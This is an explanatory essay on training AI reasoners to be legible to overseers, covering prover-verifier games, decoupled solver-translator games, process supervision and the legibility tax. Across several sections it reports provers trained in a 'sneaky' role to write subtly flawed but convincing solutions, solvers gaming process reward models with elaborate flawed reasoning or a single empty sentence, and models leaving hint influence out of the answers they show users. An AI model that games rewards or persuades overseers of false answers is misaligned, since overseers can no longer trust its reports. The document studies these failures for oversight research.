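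Allowing mistakes in the single-message game breaks the guarantee. Hammond and Adam-Day give an example with four possible inputs in which a valid protocol is not an equilibrium. If one input is much more common than the others, the equilibrium is not a valid protocol either. Validity depends on the worst case, but the players minimise their average loss, so the verifier can do best by getting the common input right and accepting most false claims on the others. Hammond and Adam-Day restore the guarantee by training on worst-case losses and letting the players exchange several messages.

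They also compared protocols on a more realistic task, in which provers based on the language model GPT-4o helped the smaller GPT-4o-mini decide whether computer programs met their specifications. Every protocol did modestly better than a verifier trained alone, and their own multi-message protocols gained the most, about 11%. This shows that arguments can help a weak judge. But the provers were arguing about programs that already existed, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning to argue would have made them worse at programming.

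### How the language-model experiment worked

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems with known answers. In their main experiment, pretraining the verifier took about a thousandth of the computing power used to pretrain the prover. Both models had also been lightly trained on mathematical text, including human-written proofs and derivations, so the prover started with a readable style.

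In each round, the verifier first learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a balanced set of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained by reinforcement learning against that verifier. A prompt randomly assigned it a helpful or sneaky role, with instructions in the sneaky role to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer. The prover's training stopped once its wrong solutions in the sneaky role scored as high as its correct ones in the helpful role. Both models then returned to their starting weights, and the new solutions joined the verifier's training data for the next round.

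The researchers tried three rewards, which treat a correct but unconvincing solution very differently. In the table, a helpful prover has written four solutions to one problem. The verifier scores are invented for illustration and average 0.5.

| Solution | Verifier score | Signed relative convincingness | Correctness-gated convincingness | Convincingness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
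| Wrong but fairly convincing | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | 1 |
| Correct but unconvincing | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The main experiment's reward, signed relative convincingness, is based on the difference between a solution's verifier score and the average score. If the difference is positive, a solution that fits the prover's role gains that amount and one that doesn't loses it. Every solution with a below-average score gets −1, whether or not it is correct. A correct solution with a below-average score can therefore earn less than a wrong one with an above-average score. The reward departs from the theorem's conditions, but Kirchner and colleagues adopted it because it worked best in practice. It also disadvantages tacit competence, because a right answer with a poor explanation gets no credit for being right.

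The correctness-gated reward gives the prover the verifier's score if the solution fits the prover's role, and a fixed penalty of −2 otherwise. A correct solution, even if badly explained, therefore always earns a helpful prover more than an incorrect one. Of the three rewards, this one best protects unexplained skill.

### What happened when only the answer counted

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover by outcome supervision, using a program that checked only the final answer. Its accuracy rose well above the level reached with the game. The solutions became longer as the prover started solving each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answers.

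To measure legibility, the researchers gave human judges 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper. The judges could reliably tell good solutions from bad when the prover had only its initial training, but they became slower and less accurate as the prover was trained for correctness. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that the judges made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. They had the most trouble with problems that the model could not reliably solve, where an overseer most needs to spot mistakes.

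*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a milder version of this effect. When researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to reading questions or for programs that passed every test, correctness increased but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The model's explanations for the reading questions were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. A later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, questions how the paper set up its main experiments on human feedback. The critique also reports a replication attempt in only one setting, which failed.

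A model that writes an unintelligible solution may have done its working in the text, in a form that people could not follow. Or it may have found the answer internally, in which case much of the text was padding. Only the second would be a sign of tacit competence. Kirchner and colleagues did not delete or alter parts of the solutions to see whether the answers changed, so their experiment cannot distinguish the two.

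*Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* offers a little evidence that useful but illegible reasoning is hard to learn. The experimenter rewarded a small language model for correct answers only if its reasoning was sufficiently illegible. The model never learned to reason both illegibly and effectively. It learned to trick a weak judge of legibility, and with a stronger judge it kept writing readable text even after ten times as much training. A model this small may have been unable to find an alternative to ordinary language, so the result is only weak evidence about the larger GPT-4-family prover.

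### Accuracy and legibility after the game

The game kept solutions readable. Over successive rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and the human judges assessed its solutions faster and better. By the end, they assessed its solutions as accurately as they had assessed those of the original prover, which solved far fewer problems.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the prover's final accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. This 20-point gap was the first measurement of the legibility tax in a prover-verifier game. OpenAI says the prover made half the improvement that training only for correctness gives. If both descriptions are right, the prover started at about 40%.

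The main human study was fairly careful. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people, randomised which solutions each person saw, and balanced correct and incorrect examples. Nobody worked on it for more than four hours, which limited learning and fatigue. The researchers excluded four judges who did no better than chance, and problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions. The results therefore describe problems that the model solves only some of the time.

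An earlier pilot study was much weaker. Ten judges, with a minute per solution, saw the rounds in order over a month, so a change between rounds could reflect practice or tiredness. Kirchner and colleagues say this may have distorted the results. The finding that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors comes only from the pilot. GPT-4's ratings provide separate evidence that the errors became subtler. It rated the average passage in the sneaky solutions as increasingly sound while still finding at least one bad passage.

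The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to attack it, and these generally needed more training to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. After the initial round, none defeated a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 training steps. Some attacks on the main verifier, which was ten times smaller, kept working until the fourth round. The researchers note that they tried only a few kinds of attack, so they can't rule out others that would work.

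These measures of legibility test whether a reader can catch errors, which is narrower than whether the reader understands the reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a trace can be coherent from line to line yet skip a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in. Kirchner and colleagues also explicitly set aside the question of how the prover found its answer. A valid derivation would earn full reward even if the prover had found the answer another way, so the improvement in legibility is not evidence that the prover learned to report how it solves problems.

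The game worked only when the verifier was somewhat weaker than the prover. Verifiers with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power gave similar results. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover that wrote badly. In one problem, a man's daughter was three times as old as a three-year-old and a fifth of his age, and the prover had to find the man's age. It wrote several sentences about introducing "useful notations", began treating ages as sums of money, and answered 385 instead of 45.

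When the verifier was the same size as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. A verifier of this size may also be able to judge many answers without help from the text, in which case the prover would gain little by writing clearly. The human ratings for this condition come from the flawed pilot, but the sample solutions had also visibly degenerated. The researchers did not tune the training for every verifier size, so the range of sizes that works may be wider than these results suggest.

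### Rewarding convincingness alone

The correctness-gated reward, which protects correct but poorly explained answers the most, led to worse training. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, and a very small model could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can then score well by recognising the style, without learning to check the mathematics. Under the main reward, the two provers became almost indistinguishable by the last round. Kirchner and colleagues may not have found the best settings for the gated reward, and they did not test its solutions on human judges.

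Their third reward came closest to supervising stated reasoning alone. They assigned the prover no role and gave it exactly the verifier's score, with nothing added for a correct answer. They called this scheme "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

In each round, the prover's accuracy rose to a peak, which was higher with larger verifiers, and then collapsed as the prover found wrong solutions that the verifier overrated. The researchers ended the round when accuracy fell below 20%, so it might have fallen further. They then trained the next verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the whole round. This generally delayed the collapse, with some setbacks for a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size. With verifiers that had up to a hundredth of the prover's computing power, training eventually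 ran for 8,000 steps without a collapse, and the larger of these verifiers needed fewer rounds to reach that point.

This pattern fits the earlier argument that rewarding explanations preserves skill only while good answers are easier to defend than bad ones. Before the collapse, solving the problem was a good way to convince the verifier. Afterwards, writing a persuasive wrong solution worked better, and training made correct answers rarer. This loss was not specific to tacit skill. It happened because the verifier was easy to fool, and would also have happened to a prover that could explain every step it took.

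Correct answers still entered the training indirectly, because each new verifier learned from solutions that researchers had labelled right or wrong using known answers. An overseer who could never establish the right answer would have no such labels to correct the verifier, and would not know when accuracy had started to fall. The experiment therefore probably understates the danger of rewarding explanations when nobody can check the results.

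The rounds in which the prover could not earn reward by fooling the verifier are more informative about tacit competence. But Kirchner and colleagues did not ask the prover for answers without reasoning before and after training, a comparison that could have revealed a suppressed skill. There is also no good evidence that this reward made solutions more legible to people. The judges showed no significant improvement across rounds, and these data again come from the pilot.

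### What the legibility tax measures

The tax in the main experiment was a smaller gain in accuracy rather than a loss. Rewarding explanations together with correct answers raised the prover's accuracy from roughly 40% to 60%, when it could have risen to 80%. This training may still have suppressed particular skills while improving others, which an average over all problems would hide.

Some of the accuracy gap may come from the training setup rather than from explaining. The helpful and sneaky provers were one model with two prompts, and the sneaky role rewarded it for wrong answers. Possibly for this reason, the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The comparison model was never trained to give wrong answers, and it trained for a fixed number of steps, whereas the game stopped each round early. The main reward also gave correct solutions no credit for correctness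 if their scores were below average, so a different reward might have reduced accuracy less.

Few researchers have repeated the experiment. In its survey of related work, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits only Kirchner and colleagues with finding that the game helps human raters. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) uses the helpful and sneaky roles for a different task, in which agents search for evidence.

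The closest replication is a baseline that Kim and Lee ran with smaller, openly available models. Their prover's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 22.3%, while training for correctness alone raised it to 57.0%. The game thus produced about a quarter of the improvement that training for correctness alone did, compared with half in the original. Kim and Lee used no human judges and changed several details, such as showing the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped after the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one. Their result is evidence that this kind of game yields lower accuracy than training for correctness alone, but it gives little indication of how large the gap usually is.

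Tandem training, a method from West (2026), suggests that a model can become easier to follow without losing much skill, at least on school mathematics. A strong model and a weaker one produce a solution together, so they succeed only if the weaker model can continue the strong model's reasoning. The reward is still for success at the task. The strong model stopped using jargon and adapted its language to its partner, while its accuracy stayed high.

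School mathematics is unlikely to reveal tacit competence, because people routinely write down the steps of its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to suit only subjects in which people can justify conclusions in words. Their counterexample is recognising a face, which Polanyi also used to introduce tacit knowledge. A large legibility tax on such a task would be much stronger evidence that training had discarded a tacit skill.

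Finally, the prover had to solve the problem and justify the answer in the same text. Models use written reasoning as working memory, so requiring them to write clearly can restrict how they solve a problem as well as how they explain it. The model trained for correctness could try several methods and ramble, whereas the helpful prover had to write text that a small verifier would trust from the first line. Accuracy may therefore have fallen because the prover had less room to work in writing, while any tacit skill stayed intact. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this made their estimate of the legibility tax too pessimistic, and suggest letting one model solve the problem freely before another turns its working into a readable proof.

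## Training experiments that separate solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggest training one model only to solve problems accurately and using a second model to write the readable proof. They hope this will reduce the legibility tax. For safety, they also prefer not to train the solver's rough working, since that pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

Under this arrangement, the reward for explanations isn't used to train the model that solves the problems. If the second model can't justify a correct answer, the explanation is worse, but the solver can still solve the problem. Kirchner and colleagues left the idea for future work, and Kim and Lee built a version of it in 2026.

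### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee first loosen the definition of checkability. The original version of completeness required the prover to be right about every problem. Theirs requires only that the verifier accept the prover's solutions whenever they are right, since a model can fail at some problems and still give checkable proofs for others. Getting the answers right becomes the job of a separate model, and training runs as follows:

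1. A solver, based on the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, trains on school mathematics problems with a reward for correct final answers. Its weights then stay fixed, and it writes 16 solutions to each problem.
2. A verifier, based on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, learns to tell rewritten solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones.
3. A translator receives a problem and one of the solver's solutions, and rewrites the solution as a clear proof. It earns reward for convincing the verifier, provided that it keeps the solver's answer.
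4. The same translator, under a different prompt, also plays a sneaky role. It receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.

Training runs for eight rounds, with the same restarts and growing store of verifier data as in the original game. Kim and Lee prove that, if the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound and the translator always keeps the solver's answer. They call such a translator "faithful", meaning only that its final answer matches the solver's. Like the theorem for the original game, the proof assumes a translator that can produce any text.

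### When the solver is wrong

When the solver makes a mistake, a translator that keeps its answer has to argue for something false. If convincing the verifier always paid, this translator would learn the same tricks as the sneaky one. Kim and Lee therefore reverse the reward in these cases. For each group of four translations, they rescale the verifier's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let *v′* be a translation's rescaled score, and let *c* be 1 if the solver was right and 0 if it was wrong. A translation that keeps the solver's answer and scores above average earns

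(2*c* − 1) × *v′*

The multiplier is +1 when the solver was right and −1 when it was wrong. All other translations in this role get −2. The scores in this table are invented for illustration.

| Translation | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer, *v′* = 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Keeps the answer, *v′* = 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Keeps the answer, *v′* = −0.7 | −2 | −2 |
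| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |

The reversal is limited because no rescaled score in a group of four can exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing defence of a wrong answer loses fewer points than an unconvincing one. Training no longer favours the most persuasive falsehoods, but it still favours a mildly persuasive one over a poor one. The translator also loses 2 points if it corrects the solver's mistake, so it learns to preserve the solver's errors as well as its skill.

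The sign, the solver's reward, the verifier's labels and the sneaky translator's instructions all depend on knowing the right answer. After training, the translator needs only the problem and the solver's solution, so an overseer could use it on problems whose answers nobody knows. The overseer would then be trusting that behavior learned on problems with known answers carries over to these, which neither Kim and Lee nor Kirchner and colleagues tested.

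### What the accuracies show

Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the apparent legibility tax was only 0.1 percentage points, or about one problem out of 1,024. The design almost guarantees this result. The prompt gives the translator the solver's final answer and tells it to end with it, so accuracy could hardly fall unless the translator failed to copy the answer.

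Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it is much less certain whether the translations are easier to check. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. The honest translations also became shorter and more structured.

Kim and Lee's sample shows that a shorter explanation isn't always clearer. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the model must find the total. The trained solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. The final translator gives the 42 and the 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps but answers 126. A reader can easily supply the missing addition, but the solver's explanation was more complete. The solver's text was also already readable, so the example shows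 little about how well a translator would handle reasoning that people cannot follow.

The models were small and old even when Kim and Lee used them. The comparison with the ordinary game was also uneven, because the ordinary prover had to start writing its proof at once, whereas the translator could draw on a solution the solver had already worked out. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover's lack of reasoning before the proof may have been another main cause of the tax. A fairer comparison would let a single prover reason privately and reward only its proof. If that prover also reached about 57%, the tax would come from not reasoning first, and a separate translator would be unnecessary.

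### Rewarding proofs without known answers

Because theorem-proving tasks often have no final answer to check, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used expert judgment instead. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score. At first, the verifier's reward depended on its format and the accuracy of its predicted score, but not on whether the flaws were real. It could therefore get full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while listing errors that did not exist.

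Shao and colleagues then trained another model to judge whether the flaws the verifier reported were real and justified its score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. This is modest evidence that rewarding reasons together with correct judgments can improve the reasons without making the judgments less accurate. However, the same kind of model both supplied the reward and measured the improvement, and the verifier may report a real flaw that wasn't what led it to its score.

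A proof-writing model trained against this verifier solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. With a great deal of computation, it also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results show that a model rewarded for written proofs can still have great mathematical skill. But in theorem proving the proof is the result, so this reward also measures success at the task. Shao and colleagues had no comparison model trained for correctness alone, so their results can't be used to estimate a legibility tax.

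### Certifying an answer and reporting how it arose

A translator writes its text after the solver has chosen an answer, so the text cannot have produced the answer, though it may still give the solver's own reasons. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to give "the exact same reasoning" as the solver, but their reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's assessment. A translator that replaces the solver's method with a neater one loses no reward, and earns more if the verifier rates the neater version higher. If the solver reached its answer by tacit skill and wrote down no reasons, the translator must invent some.

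Such a justification can still be sound. A justification certifies an answer if it gives the reader good grounds to accept the answer, and reports if it describes how the answer was produced. *TRUE* (2026) aims to certify. It treats an explanation as a list of operations and counts it as trustworthy if a separate program, which never sees the original problem, can carry them out and get the correct answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) comes closer to reporting. It has a model's reasoning rewritten so that a reader could predict how the model would answer a changed version of the question, while the original answer stays the same. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) treats the two aims as separate properties and finds, as its title states, that rewarding correct answers guarantees neither.

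### One counterexample, several explanations

The easily checked counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable helped to find has since acquired several explanations. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced it on 19 July 2026. The map is

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

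Van den Essen (2026) shows in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that, once the determinant is known, a reader can rule out a polynomial inverse without finding points that the map sends to the same place. If a map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can factor into simpler polynomials, but the third component here is *x*(2 − 3*xy* − *x*²*z*).

Van den Essen has worked on the conjecture since 1985, and when he first saw the map it was "not at all clear" to him how Alpöge had found it. He then looked for a way to derive it without AI. He started with *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z*, which also factors, and assumed that the other two components contain *z* only to the first power. He made the simplest choice at each step until the requirement of a constant determinant fixed the remaining numbers. The result is Fable's map with its coordinates rescaled.

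The algebra is elementary, but van den Essen knew that a counterexample existed, and a former student's remark about the known map's third component had given him a clue. Van den Essen had thought it too much to hope that an even simpler polynomial, *x* + *x*²*y*, could be part of a counterexample, but later found that it could. Much of the difficulty was in judging what was worth trying, which a finished derivation doesn't show.

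Tao explains the same map differently, as multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been the linear polynomial. For example, (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) could be any one of its three factors times the product of the other two. Once the scale of the factors is fixed, three different pairs of polynomials therefore give the same cubic. If the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, we can still tell which root came from which polynomial after a small change to the cubic, so the map is locally reversible.

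Tao then has to cut these spaces down to three dimensions while keeping both properties. He calls it a miracle that, for one kind of cut, the starting points form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He proves this by calculation and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Neither explanation is presented as a description of what Fable did, but both are useful because they show people how to build such maps. According to the chronology in Gao (2026), *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, an infinite family of counterexamples appeared one day after the first, and a geometric explanation by the mathematician David Speyer three days later. Gao extended the construction to every dimension above two, with Fable's help on the proofs. AI can also help with explanation. *Divisors in projective bundles over the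 projective line* (2026) credits Andy Jiang, who used AI, with an earlier geometric account posted the day after the announcement.

None of this shows that the skill was tacit for Fable, because Fable may have written out its whole search. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, still wanted more than a correct result. He said in Roytburg's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues argue in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) that a proof checker examines only the end of a search, while the sense of direction that guided the search remains in the model's learned weights.

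### Judgments that no proof can settle

The certificate is enough to show whether the Jacobian conjecture is true, but many judgments have no such certificate. Suppose a solver diagnoses lung disease from X-rays and relies partly on a mark left by one hospital's machine, because that hospital treats sicker patients. A translator rewarded for convincing doctors might describe a faint shadow instead. The description doesn't prove the diagnosis, and it hides the solver's reliance on the mark. Doctors at another hospital, whose machine leaves no mark, would have no warning that the solver may fail there.

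The decoupled game might expose part of this problem when true diagnoses are available for training. If explanations of right and wrong diagnoses were equally plausible, the sneaky translator would quickly become as convincing as the honest one, and the verifier would not learn to resist it. That would warn the overseer that the explanations cannot show whether a diagnosis is right, but it would not show what the solver was relying on. Without known diagnoses, the overseer would not get this warning.

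An overseer who needs a report should therefore keep the solver's rough working as well as the translation. For a recent result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic published the technical argument in a paper and Claude's account of how it reached the result in a separate appendix. Such an account could be mistaken or invented, but a polished answer can omit information that is in the working. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases in which a model acknowledged in its working that a misleading hint had influenced it, and found that the answer shown to the user left this out 55.4% of the time.

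## Training experiments that reward each step in mathematics

The decoupled game puts no pressure on the solver to make its working readable. Process supervision instead grades each step of the working. Researchers have tested this method mostly on mathematics, where software can check many of the answers and trained people can check most of the steps.

### Where step labels come from

Whether rewarding each step selects against tacit competence depends on how graders treat a correct step given without a reason. For example, a solver might correctly state midway through a problem that the first 100 odd numbers add up to 10,000, without deriving it.

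Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that stated something false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. The claim about odd numbers passes this test. Lightman and colleagues used a stricter rule. To get even a neutral label, a step had to be correct, reasonable and limited to computations that are easy to verify. A labeler who couldn't easily confirm the sum was therefore supposed to mark it negative. Training a solver on these labels would penalise some correct leaps that the first rule allows.

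To avoid the cost of human labels, many developers score each step by how often continuations from it reach a correct answer, as *MM-PRM* (2025) describes. A wrong step can score well by this method because a correct answer can still follow from it, as Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads only ordinary language. These labels depend on whether a step can be proved, not on whether a person finds it clear.

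Researchers train a process reward model by showing it a solution up to the end of a step and adjusting it to predict that step's label. They can then use its scores to reward the solver during training, which changes the solver, or they can leave the solver unchanged and use the scores to choose among its finished solutions or to guide it as it writes one.

### Step labels in school mathematics

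Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, compared outcome and process supervision using a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with right answers, how often human raters found at least one wrong step, which they call the trace error rate. In one solution with a wrong step, about how many face masks a man uses in two days, the model reached the correct answer of 12 after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

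In the most outcome-based method tested, the model saw five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. In the most process-based method, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers took the most common answer from 96 attempts at each problem. The outcome-based method got 23.5% of answers wrong and the process-based method 22.3%, but their trace error rates, which measure how often a right answer came from bad reasoning, were 19.8% and 11.4%.

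The best-known result is a fall in trace errors from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the 14.0% comes from a different, larger model in earlier work by other researchers. The 3.4% comes from a system that used an outcome reward model, which learns from final answers alone to predict whether a solution will end correctly. The corresponding system with human step labels had a 3.8% error rate. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is well within the noise, since the 3.4% could be anywhere from 0% to 6.8% depending on whether one rater or both must see an error.

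Most of the improvement came from choosing among solutions. The model trained to imitate human solutions had a trace error rate of 11.4% with majority voting and 3.5% when a process reward model helped choose among its 96 attempts. Also training the solver on step scores did not reduce the rate further.

In that training, the solver proposed 96 versions of each step, the process reward model picked the best, and the solver continued from there. It then learned to imitate the finished solutions. The table shows how often each solver's final answer was wrong without a reward model to choose among its attempts.

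| Training | One attempt | Most common of 96 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| Then final answers | 35.0% | 20.2% |
| Then process reward model | 34.4% | 17.6% |
| Then outcome reward model | 31.2% | 17.8% |

Rewarding steps improved the solver's final-answer accuracy at least as much as rewarding answers did. This is evidence against the view that step-level training generally weakens a solver. But the training relied on more than stated reasoning. The annotators saw a reference solution, the process reward model started from the weights of the outcome reward model, and the researchers kept whichever of five rounds gave the fewest wrong answers.

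The solver had already learned to write as people do before step-level training began, so any habit of skipping steps may have weakened earlier. Uesato and colleagues did not ask the solver for answers without written reasoning before and after training, so their results can't show what happened to skills it could not state.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels for 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Before starting the main phase, labelers had to match the researchers' judgments on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

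The researchers mostly gave labelers solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly. Each contained at least one mistake the model had missed. In a smaller simulation, in which a large reward model replaced the human labelers, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

For the main test, a solver based on GPT-4 generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the process reward model chose one. On 500 test problems, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. It did better than an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions available. On recent exam questions in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, with 100 solutions per question, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the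 majority vote.

A majority vote ignores the reasoning, so the process reward model's advantage over it shows that the written steps carried extra information about which answers were right. The advantage over the outcome reward model is harder to interpret because the two models were trained on different data. In a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the feedback. Step labels still worked better at every amount of data they tested. The researchers think this is because a step label shows where a solution went wrong, whereas a reward model trained on outcome labels must infer this.

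Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out reinforcement learning and never used the process reward model to train the solver. They tuned the solver only to write its solutions in separate lines, using solutions that had reached the right answer. These results therefore do not show that tacit skill survives step-level training.

Suppose the solver gets a problem right through an intuitive step it can't justify. The process reward model may give that solution a low score and choose another, so the system loses the correct answer. But the solver hasn't changed, so it is just as likely to produce the same step next time. If the researchers had used the score as a training reward, the step would have become rarer unless the solver also learned to justify it.

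### The hope of understandable steps

Uesato and colleagues suggest that process supervision may favour reasoning that people understand, because people must understand a step to approve it. Rewarding outcomes can favour a strategy that nobody understands, if that strategy is the easiest way to get a good result. But they note that software can improve the layout of a computer chip by measuring its size and power use, whereas judging each design decision requires detailed expert knowledge. They therefore think process supervision can compete in general only if people's understanding improves, perhaps with help from AI. They also caution that most of a model's reasoning may happen internally, without appearing in the trace.

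OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) was more optimistic and said that process supervision has "a negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain". An alignment tax is the loss of performance that sometimes comes with a safer method, so a negative one means that the method improves performance as well as safety. The announcement added that nobody knew how far this would hold outside mathematics.

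OpenAI described the result as coming from a model trained by rewarding each correct step, but in the experiment the step labels trained the reward model, not the solver. The experiment shows that a reward model trained on steps picks better solutions than one trained on outcomes, but not that a solver can train on step scores without doing worse. The older experiment on school problems is more relevant to that question, and it found no loss of accuracy under favourable conditions.

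### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step scores

Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading reasoning model without a process reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labelers can't produce enough of them.
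- A solver trained against a learned reward model will exploit the model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation. It lists them among its unsuccessful attempts and gives no results for them, but says its failure does not mean they can't work.

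A further reason, which bears more directly on tacit competence, is that DeepSeek suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what a model could discover. It therefore rewarded its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, a problem that DeepSeek later reduced with a reward for keeping to one language.

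This shows that a solver can become very good without any reward for its individual steps. DeepSeek reports no comparable run that rewarded steps, so it's unclear whether doing so would have held the solver back. The full DeepSeek-R1 model, which also trained on thousands of examples of more human-like reasoning, did slightly better on the AIME, at 79.8%, but worse on a Chinese mathematics competition, at 78.8% against 88.1%. The two models differed in several other ways, so neither result shows whether human patterns of reasoning limit a solver.

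*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) observes that rewarding only answers treats a solver that derives an answer the same as one that guesses it and then checks. It conjectures that such training encourages guessing, and recommends penalising this method as well as wrong answers. Penalising lucky guesses seems reasonable, but a solver with tacit competence may also guess and check, and its guesses may be unusually good. Ramanujan often worked in much this way. A penalty on the method would discourage skilled guessing as well as lucky guessing, unless the grader could tell them apart.

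### How solvers game step scores

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a solver trains on step scores alone, with no separate reward for correct answers (*w* = 0 in the earlier illustration). They trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 AIME, using two publicly available process reward models in separate runs.

The first reward model, Skywork, estimates at each step the chance that the solution will succeed. The solver's reward was the estimate at the last step. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. The solver had learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning.

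To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained solver's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. The other 57% didn't depend on wording, but little of it can be real progress, since almost all the answers were wrong.

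The second reward model, from the Qwen family, looks for the first mistake, and the solver's reward was the lowest score of any step in its solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The solver had stopped attempting the problems and answered each one with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mathematical error, so it got a perfect score.

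These runs provide little evidence about the loss of existing skill, because such a small solver could answer hardly any AIME problems before training. But a skilled solver would have faced the same incentive under the Qwen reward. No solution could score more than the empty sentence, and a real solution would score less whenever the reward model gave one of its steps a lower score. Training would then select against solving the problem, whether or not the solver could explain its reasoning.

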